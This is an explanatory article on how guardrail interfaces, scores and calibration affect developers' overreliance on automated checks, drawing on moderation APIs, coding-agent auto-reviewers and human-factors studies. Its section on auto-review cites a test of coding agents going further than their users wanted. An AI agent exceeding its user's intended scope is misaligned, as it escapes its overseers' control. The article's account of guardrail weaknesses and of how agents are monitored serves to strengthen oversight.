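# How the Interface of Safety Tools Affects Developers' Overreliance on Automated Guardrails

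## What is a guardrail, and when does relying on it become overreliance?

In AI development, a guardrail is an automated check outside the model that labels, blocks or lets through an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such tools, describes an algorithm that takes in content such as a user's prompt and the model's reply, and determines whether some action could reduce the risk in it. The guardrail may stop the prompt, change the reply or show the user a warning. Many developers get their guardrails ready-made from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and know them mainly through the labels, numbers, buttons and documentation they see.

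Guardrails make mistakes, so a developer who uses one must still check some of its results. Overreliance means skipping or relaxing those checks when the tool's actual error rates do not justify it. Researchers studied this problem long before language models existed, mostly in aviation, process control and medicine, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

### Content filters and coding agents

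Suppose a company puts a chat model into a homework app. Its developer is an integrator, someone who builds a product with a model or guardrail that somebody else made. The app sends each pupil's message through a content filter before it reaches the model, and may run the model's reply through the same filter. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one such filter, which returns an overall flag along with flags and scores for categories such as harassment and self-harm. The integrator writes code that acts on this output, and the filter then runs thousands of times with nobody watching.

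A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve or refuse the action. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, a second model reviews the actions instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow requests to step outside it. These automatic reviewers are guardrails that take over the judgements developers would otherwise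 make at permission prompts.

Developers still have plenty of work to do in both cases. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the content filter Azure AI Content Safety gives no general accuracy figure because, it says, accuracy depends on the customer's use and data, so integrators have to measure it themselves. It advises them to collect real examples with human labels, measure how often the filter wrongly blocks or wrongly allows content, choose the severity level at which to block, check whether errors are concentrated in particular groups of users or kinds of content, and keep monitoring after launch. It also recommends having people review flagged content and giving users a way to report mistakes. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the scores for logs, audit trails and human-review queues, and advises against treating them as an automatic decision to block. The developer's work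 also includes reading the logs, sampling what the filter let through, and dealing with incidents when something harmful reaches a user. For a coding agent, the equivalent tasks are setting the sandbox's limits, checking records of what the reviewer approved, reading the finished code and repairing any damage.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that builds in several of these duties. A model labels short videos, and the system accepts a label automatically only when the prediction is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. The rest go to human annotators. Quality checkers sample the automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones, and corrections that creators win on appeal go back into training. The developers also broke the errors down by language. In the language group where the model did worst, it wrongly flagged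 13.2% of harmless items, which an overall figure would have hidden.

Few developers have that much support. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users bear almost the entire burden of overseeing AI agents, and that they get plenty of advice to review and double-check but hardly any means of doing it well.

### A hundred thousand requests

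A typical content filter works out a score for each item and compares it with a threshold, the score at which its answer changes from pass to flag. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule for commercial filters as

$$G(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } S(y) \le \tau \\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *y* is the model's output, *S(y)* its risk score and *τ* the threshold. An output at or below the threshold goes through unchanged, and anything above it disappears. The final label (safe or unsafe, allow or block) is the verdict. A verdict can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful item that the guardrail lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags; engineers also call these false negatives and false positives. Lowering the threshold cuts misses and adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Kuamr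 and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, argue that no product escapes this trade-off.

Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful. Its guardrail misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 (false alarms) | 98,010 | 99,000 |
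| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate measure how likely a verdict is to be wrong, given what an item really is. A developer looking at a verdict needs its predictive value, which is how likely that verdict is to be correct. This is about 48% for a flag (900 of 1,890 flags are correct) and about 99.9% for a pass (98,010 of 98,110).

So a guardrail with a false-alarm rate of only 1% is wrong in more than half of its flags, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Predictive value depends on the base rate, the share of harmful items in the traffic. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same guardrail's flags would be right about 8% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, they would be right 99% of the time. A vendor's benchmark figure can therefore mislead an integrator whose users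 are mostly well behaved.

The 99.9% figure for passes also deserves some suspicion, because 99% of passed requests would be harmless even with no guardrail. The guardrail improves on that, but it still lets through one in ten harmful requests.

These numbers are invented but roughly realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary and went to the automatic reviewer, which denied 7, or about 1% of those it reviewed. This is not a count of harmful actions, since some denials may be false alarms and any harmful actions the reviewer missed are left out. In a synthetic test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted.

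The integrator in the example would learn little from a small spot check. If she reads 100 passed requests picked at random, the chance that she finds no miss is (98,010/98,110)<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. If the guardrail were far worse and missed half of all harmful requests, she would still have about a 60% chance of finding no miss. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss from the original guardrail, she would have to read roughly 2,900 passed requests.

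Testing a guardrail on items already known to be harmful is much more efficient than learning from everyday use. Microsoft suggests starting an evaluation with about 50 examples per category. If all 50 were harmful, a guardrail with a 10% miss rate would let through five on average, and the chance of it missing none would be about one in 200. Fifty items still leave the true rate uncertain (five misses would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%), and a fixed test set cannot include kinds of abuse that users have not yet invented. Even so, it is a far better guide than everyday experience, which leads the integrator to trust passes whether or not the guardrail is reliable.

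### Following a flag and trusting silence

Automation researchers distinguish compliance from reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) defines compliance as responding to an alarm and taking the action it calls for, and reliance as treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. An integrator complies when she blocks a flagged request, and relies when she lets an unflagged one through without checking it. Over-compliance is accepting the tool's alarms or suggestions without confirming them, and over-reliance, in this narrow sense, is ceasing to monitor because no alarm has sounded. The broader term "overreliance" covers both.

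In principle, how readily a person follows a flag (compliance) should depend only on how often flags are right, and how far she trusts a pass (reliance) only on how often passes are right. In 2012, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this on 60 students in Israel in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. The students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and had to say whether a 3 was among them. In the aided rounds, a red light for "threat" or a green light for "no threat" came first, and the experimenters varied how often each colour was right. As expected, changing the accuracy of the green light made no difference to how students treated the red one. But the accuracy of the red light did affect their reliance on the green one. When the red light was right only 75% of the time, students gave the green light no weight at all, although it was right 90% of the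 time.

False alarms can make people trust a tool less, both when it flags something and when it stays silent. But the experiment is weak evidence that an integrator who finds half of a guardrail's flags wrong would also grow wary of its passes. Half of the experiment's images contained the target, and every student learned after each image whether the answer was correct. In a product, harmful items are rare, and a miss usually goes unnoticed until somebody complains.

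Overreliance can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong flag or recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found both among medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. Some withheld a safe medicine after a false alert, and some prescribed a dangerous one when no alert appeared. An integrator makes an error of commission when she suspends a customer's account over a false alarm, and an error of omission when she takes an empty log of flags as proof that a new feature is safe.

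Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite other available evidence to the contrary. Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action, although *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition in the 32 publications it reviewed and proposed its own. Approval fatigue is the usual name for the same effect with permission prompts, which users come to approve by habit.

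### When reliance is a mistake

Relying on a tool is not a fault in itself. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. The students with the blurred grids were guilty of disuse. Wiczorek and colleagues measured how well these students told targets from non-targets on a scale called *d′*, where higher is better. With the more accurate lights, a person who ignored the image and simply obeyed the light would have scored 3.03. The students had both the light and the image but reached 2.39 in their best round, so their own judgement made the result worse.

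Overreliance depends on which checks people drop and whether the error rates and consequences justify dropping them, not on how much people say they trust the tool. Drnec and colleagues cite operators who reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system, particularly under a heavy workload.

In the worked example, about one passed request in 981 is harmful. If reading a request takes one unit of effort and the reader recognises every harmful one, reading all the passes is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 981 units of damage. If the reader recognises only half of them, that threshold doubles. Leaving the passes to the filter is sensible for insults in a game's chat channel. For an agent's commands on a production database, a single miss could easily outweigh the effort of thousands of checks, so leaving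 the passes to the filter would be overreliance, even at the same error rates. In either case, skipping even occasional samples or tests is harder to justify, because the developer then can't tell whether one pass in 981 is harmful or one in 100.

The comparison also depends on what the person would do without the tool. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse partly to people overlooking that they can choose between automated and manual work, or misjudging the value of each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers refused dangerous commands in permission prompts 13.6% of the time, while the company's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. A developer who replaces such weak manual review with the automatic reviewer gets a better check.

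This is a vendor's test of its own product, and it compares the reviewer with people approving prompts in the middle of other work. It doesn't compare the reviewer with a colleague who reads the code before release, or with a sandbox that keeps the agent away from customer data. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and OpenAI wants its reviewer to complement sandbox design and monitoring, not replace them. A developer who stops answering prompts because the reviewer is better at it may be right to do so, but the 89% result doesn't justify loosening the sandbox or no longer reading the code.

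## What do guardrail tools report, and how far can their scores be trusted?

The integrator with the homework app gets several fields back for each message, but her code may read only one, which is true or false. That value is the result of a short calculation, and each step drops some information that could have helped her decide whether to review the verdict.

### From logits to true or false

Many guardrails are language models. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, reads a conversation along with a list of forbidden kinds of content. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if "unsafe", adds a category. Like any language model, it picks its next word by computing a number, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Words with higher logits are more likely to be picked.

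Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual way to get a score from these numbers. It keeps the logits of the two label words, ignores all the others, and rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

With a logit of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.88.

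The rescaling leaves out any probability the model gave to other words. Suppose a model gives "safe" 70%, "unsafe" 20% and all other words 10%. The formula above returns a score of 0.22 (20 out of 90). *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local language settings, instead takes the probability of the word the model wrote and, if that word was "safe", subtracts that probability from 1, which gives 0.30. With a threshold of 0.25, the message would pass under the formula above but be flagged under *TWGuard*'s method.

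The threshold removes much more information. A guard that writes the more likely of two words has a built-in threshold of 50%, so it returns "unsafe" whether the probability of that word is 51% or 99.9%. If the tool then merges its categories into one overall flag, the integrator's code can't distinguish a threat from a rude word either.

Some guards use more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, an open guard from Alibaba, can also label content "controversial", and the integrator has to decide whether to treat that as safe or unsafe. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both options and reports F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught and is 100% for a perfect guard. Changing only how "controversial" was counted changed the largest Qwen3Guard's score. On user requests, it scored 76.5% when the label counted as unsafe and 83.7% when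 it counted as safe. On model responses, counting it as unsafe scored about two points higher.

A newer kind of guard writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, which can make its scores almost unusable. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of the scores from one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, were at zero or one. Integrators normally raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but doing so has little effect when so few scores fall in between. When Na allowed only 1% of harmless items to be flagged, the guard's recall, the share of harmful items it catches, fell to about a tenth of its previous level. Na was promoting a rival guard that skips the reasoning, but *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports that reasoning can hurt recall at strict false-alarm limits, even when it improves accuracy.

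### What the main services return

Commercial guardrails do these steps on the provider's side and pass on different parts of the result.

| Tool | What the integrator's code receives | What the score or level describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | One overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | The model's confidence that the content falls in the category |
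| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A confidence level for each category (NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH) and the action taken | How likely the content is to be harmful |
| Gemini API | The model's reply, or an error if a filter blocks it | The probability of harm, which stays on Google's side |
| Llama Guard and similar open models | A word such as "safe", sometimes with a category | Nothing, unless the integrator works out a score from the logits |

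OpenAI's format gives the most detail, but a score of zero can mean either that the model found nothing or that it didn't check the input. According to OpenAI, harassment, hate and several other categories work only on text, so an image sent on its own gets a zero for each of them. A separate field lists which kinds of input each score covers. OpenAI can also return moderation results along with a generated reply. If the check fails, the code gets an error object instead of scores, and a program that only looks for a flag set to true could mistake the failure for a pass. When the reply is streamed to the user, the scores arrive only after the whole reply is finished.

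OpenAI's endpoint doesn't return the threshold it uses to flag messages. Developers can set their own thresholds on the category scores, but OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that these thresholds may need recalibration. A cut-off of 0.8 tested in spring may flag a different share of messages by autumn.

Bedrock reports confidence as a word rather than a number. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two scales that use the same four words, one for the guardrail's confidence that content is harmful and one for the filter strength that the integrator chooses. At HIGH strength, the filter blocks content rated HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW confidence. At LOW strength, it blocks only content rated HIGH confidence. An integrator who sets the strength to HIGH, expecting to block only clear cases, will therefore also block content rated LOW confidence.

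Bedrock's detect mode, in which the guardrail reports what it finds but blocks nothing, is a good way to discover such a mistake before users do. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives a sample record for violence, with a filter strength of HIGH, a confidence of LOW, "detected" set to true and an action of NONE. The guardrail detected violent content and would have blocked it outside detect mode. But NONE is also the confidence level for harmless content and the strength setting that turns a filter off, so a developer skimming the log could easily mistake this record for a clean result. A missing record doesn't necessarily mean the content was harmless either. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, an integrator can switch off the evaluation of prompts or of responses, and the results for that side then don't appear.

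Gemini's filters rate the probability of harm, not its severity. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would call the second more severe. Microsoft's Azure filter has integrators choose the severity level at which to block. A "high" rating therefore means probable harm in Gemini but serious harm in Azure. In Bedrock, "high" is a strength setting that blocks even doubtful cases.

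When a Gemini filter blocks something, the request returns an error instead of the blocked content. The error code "safety" covers both the user's input and the model's response, so it doesn't show whether the pupil's question or the model's answer triggered the filter in the homework app. A developer who tries the same prompt in Google AI Studio, a web page for testing prompts, can see the category and probability by hovering over the "Content blocked" message. Google's sample error for the API contains only a code and a general message.

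### What calibration measures

A score of 0.9 suggests that nine out of ten such items are harmful, which is correct only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are correct. Confidence here is the probability that a guard gives to its own verdict, so a score of 0.1 for "unsafe" is 90% confidence in "safe".

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers run the guard on labelled items and sort its verdicts into bins by confidence. For each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

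$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of verdicts, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Studies often use ten bins, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
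|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75% | 40 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 75–100% | 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11 percentage points. This guard is overconfident, and 9 of the 11 points come from its highest-confidence verdicts.

A guard can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be bad at finding harm. If 1% of messages are harmful, a guard that passes every message with 99% confidence is right 99% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it misses every harmful message. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a milder case among general-purpose language models used as moderators. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Its calibration error on harmful items alone was 31%.

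### What researchers have measured

In an early systematic check of guard models, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 9 open guards on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on user prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on model responses, from MD-Judge. Most of the confidences they plotted for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were between 90% and 100%.

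These averages combine widely varying results. WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% depending on the set of prompts. The original Llama Guard's error on responses to adversarial prompts ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which chat model had written the response. Switching a product to a new chat model may therefore change how reliable its guardrail's scores are, even if the guardrail stays the same.

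In the study, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9% on adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. An F1 that high means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than that share. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of the calibration error must therefore come from correct verdicts with low confidence. For an integrator who sends unsure cases to a person, this miscalibration would waste reviewers' time more than it would hide mistakes.

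Several teams measured calibration again in 2026. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven test sets. Hu ran four guards on the same items as the general-purpose models. Na measured ResponseGuard, the guard that skips the reasoning. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested six public guards on records of AI agents' actions and on safety policies supplied with the input, which were unfamiliar to most of the guards.

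| Guard | ECE | Tested on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 9.5% | Prompts and responses | Lek and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 12.7% | Prompts and responses | Lek and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | Prompts and responses | Lek and colleagues |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 8.8% | Prompts and responses | Lek and colleagues |
| Four older guards | 7.6–17.8% | Prompts, responses and other text | Hu |
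| ResponseGuard (2B) | 4.3% | Text and images | Na |
| Six public guards | 8.2–49.2% | Agent records and supplied policies | Pham and colleagues |

For ordinary chat, the widely used guards have improved little. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on the same test sets. Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE was close to 14%. The lower figures for LLaDA-Guard and ResponseGuard show that better calibration is possible, though the guards' own developers reported them. Two of Hu's four guards were also trained on data that overlapped with the test. Where no overlap was documented, the four guards' average error was 13%.

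The gap between guards' confidence and their accuracy is larger when they monitor agents. Every public guard that Pham and colleagues tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three unfamiliar test sets. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 2–9% on familiar prompts and responses, and 40–49% on the new kinds of input. A developer who uses a filter built for chat on a coding agent's log faces much the same problem, and the scores will look no different from those it gives on chat.

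The figures also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. On the same collection of prompts from OpenAI, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 4.5% in Pham and colleagues' study and 28.8% in Lek and colleagues'. A likely reason is how the studies treated the label "controversial". Lek and colleagues used the strict setting, and their F1 for this model was also 13 points lower, which fits the pattern in *REALGUARD*. Quoting a calibration figure without its test settings would therefore be a mistake.

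A score can also measure something other than what its label suggests. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The guards were supposed to judge only the response, but Qwen3Guard's flag rate was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, and WildGuard's was 31 points higher. The change was below one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. In the homework app, a flag on a good refusal may be caused by the pupil's question.

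Almost all of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers can read their logits. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because, they said, those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Pham and colleagues couldn't compute an ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the companies' interfaces didn't supply the probabilities. The figures above therefore don't apply to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Bedrock or Gemini, whose scores may be better or worse calibrated. An integrator can find out only by testing those scores on her own labelled examples.

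### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct the scores. It divides both logits by a number *T* before computing the score, and engineers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. For example, if the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" differ by 4, a *T* of 2 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.88. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores or the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Custom thresholds need more care, because a message with these logits would be flagged at a threshold of 0.9 before the correction but pass after it.

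Temperature scaling works well when the labelled examples resemble the items the guard will meet. Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the test items, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The ECE of Na's ResponseGuard fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues set a harder test by fitting the temperature on one dataset and applying it to all the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

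Contextual calibration corrects a guard model's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" without labelled examples. It measures the bias by having the model score an empty input, such as a single space, and then divides later safe and unsafe scores by the corresponding scores for that input. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original Llama Guard rated a single space as 75.5% likely to be safe. If it rated a message 70% safe and 30% unsafe, calibration would give 0.70/0.755 = 0.93 for safe and 0.30/0.245 = 1.22 for unsafe, which is 57% unsafe once the two are rescaled to add up to 100%. This changes the verdict from safe to unsafe at a 50% threshold, which temperature scaling can't do.

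The correction can easily overshoot. WildGuard rated the single space 99.5% safe, or 0.5% unsafe, and dividing by that 0.5% multiplies every "unsafe" score by about 200. After rescaling, a message that it rated 98% safe would come out as about 80% unsafe. On two collections of only harmful prompts, the correction brought WildGuard's ECE down to 0.2% or less, but on OpenAI's mixed collection the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. For most of the other guards, contextual calibration modestly improved calibration on prompts. On responses, it often made calibration worse.

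Both methods need the guard's logits or probabilities, so an integrator can't apply them to a service that returns only a verdict or a level. Some developers now build calibration into training. Pham and colleagues showed their guard the same case in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record, and penalised it when its confidence didn't match its accuracy across those forms. They penalised overconfidence more heavily, because a person can still review a low-confidence verdict. The resulting guard had errors of 6–10% on the unfamiliar test sets, compared with an average of 18% when they used temperature scaling instead of the penalty.

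### When a score informs and when it misleads

A badly calibrated score can still rank items usefully. Referring the least confident half of ResponseGuard's cases elsewhere reduced the error rate among the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. The benefit depends on the model. In Hu's tests, setting aside the least confident half cut Gemma-2-9B's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B's only from 32.2% to 24.7%. An integrator with time to review a hundred messages a day can use a score to choose them, provided she has checked that errors are concentrated among the least confident cases.

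A separate model can add such an ordering even to a tool that returns only verdicts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct, and tested them on kinds of data they had not seen in training. They used three open guards as substitutes for commercial ones. The estimates were poor as percentages, with an ECE above 20% in every case, but better for ranking decisions. Overall, 33–44% of the guards' decisions were wrong, but in the 24–36% of decisions selected using the best rankings, at most 10% were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the estimates to sort decisions and advise against reading them as a measure of accuracy.

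Reading a score as a percentage is much riskier, even with a guard that did well in a calibration test, again because of the base rate. Hu's test items were about half harmful and half harmless, and Lek and colleagues' formula for turning LLaDA-Guard's output into a probability assumes the same even split. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on such a mix and gives a message a score of 0.9. The odds of harm in that mix are 9 to 1. In traffic where only 1% of messages are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A dashboard that showed "90% likely harmful" beside this message would overstate the probability by a factor of about eleven. A message in this traffic would need a score of 0.99 to have even a 50% chance of being harmful.

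The integrator can replace the 90% with her own estimate. She could take 100 messages from her app that scored close to 0.9, have someone label them, and count the harmful ones. If she found eight, the true share would probably be between 4% and 15%. This estimate is rough, but far closer than the score. She would have to repeat the count after the provider upgraded the model, or if a new group of users changed the mix of messages.

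## Why do people check less when an automatic system is checking?

An integrator can easily put off labelling a hundred messages by hand, and doing it again after each upgrade, while her filter seems to work. Research on pilots, nurses and laboratory volunteers describes two opposite ways people come to neglect such checks. They stop checking for problems themselves when an aid rarely raises an alarm and is usually right, and they stop responding to alarms when an aid raises many and is usually wrong. A single guardrail could cause both problems. In the earlier example with 100,000 requests, 99.9% of the passes were correct, but only 48% of the flags were.

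### A quiet aid that is usually right

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults fly a simple flight simulation on a computer. While the participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, the computer monitored four gauges. The gauges showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and the computer corrected most of them. The participants knew it would miss some and they had to catch those themselves. A green "OK" light stayed on during a miss, so only the gauge showed that something was wrong.

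For half of the participants, the computer caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants in the switching group were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while those in the constant group continued to catch far fewer. The constant group neglected the gauges just as much when the computer missed nearly half of the malfunctions as when it missed one in eight. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant group then did better, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the switching group.

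People neglected to check the computer's work when they had other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had three tasks to handle, after about 20 minutes they caught fewer of the computer's misses if its reliability was constant than if it changed. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the misses very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

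A second well-known experiment added a group with no aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students flew a similar simulation. She published the experiment with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

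| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid made many errors of omission and commission, but they still did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid therefore helped if all events mattered equally, but it would have done more harm than good if each of those 12 had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one.

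The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain these errors. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task, but this correlation comes from a questionnaire that only 39 people filled in afterwards.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both kinds of error through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, so they don't notice what the aid has missed. When the aid gives wrong advice, they may not look for contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

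*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

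### When most alarms need no action

Hospital monitors are one example of how people respond to a noisy aid. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 alarms from patient monitors in one intensive care unit over 31 days. That is about one alarm every 88 seconds at each occupied bed, and staff acted on 5% of the alarms.

Other counts of false alarms seem to differ widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts false alarms at 86–99.5%, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. A valid alarm can signal a real drop in a patient's oxygen level that corrects itself within seconds and needs no response. In a children's unit described in *Detecting False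 Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, staff classed 68% of 2,176 alarms as false and another 26% as caused by their own handling of the patient or equipment. Only 5.5% led to a change in treatment.

Guardrails have the same problem. A filter may flag a mild insult that the homework app's owner is happy to tolerate. A test against labelled examples would count this flag as correct, but the person who reads the review queue would see it as one more interruption. She could lose patience with the filter even if its predictive value is high in such tests.

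Large numbers of alarms alone don't prove that staff have become less responsive. The 5% figure is also ambiguous, since tired nurses may have overlooked some alarms that needed action. Some evidence about behaviour comes from a national survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, cited in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. American regulators have also attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. But researchers still measure alarms much more thoroughly than staff responses. Dong and Yang (2026), in *From perception to response*, reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards and found that reporting on how staff reassessed patients and called for help was incomplete.

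### Crying wolf and probability matching

In laboratory experiments, people react more slowly to alarms or ignore them altogether after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two ways people respond to alarms they can't verify. Some respond to all of them or to none, which is the rational choice if every alarm looks alike. Many others respond about as often as alarms prove true, which is called probability matching. If 80% of alarms are true, they respond to roughly 80%.

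Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true feels reasonable but gives worse results. If 80% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, responding to every alarm is right 80% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 80% of alarms is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because she acts on some false alarms and ignores some true ones.

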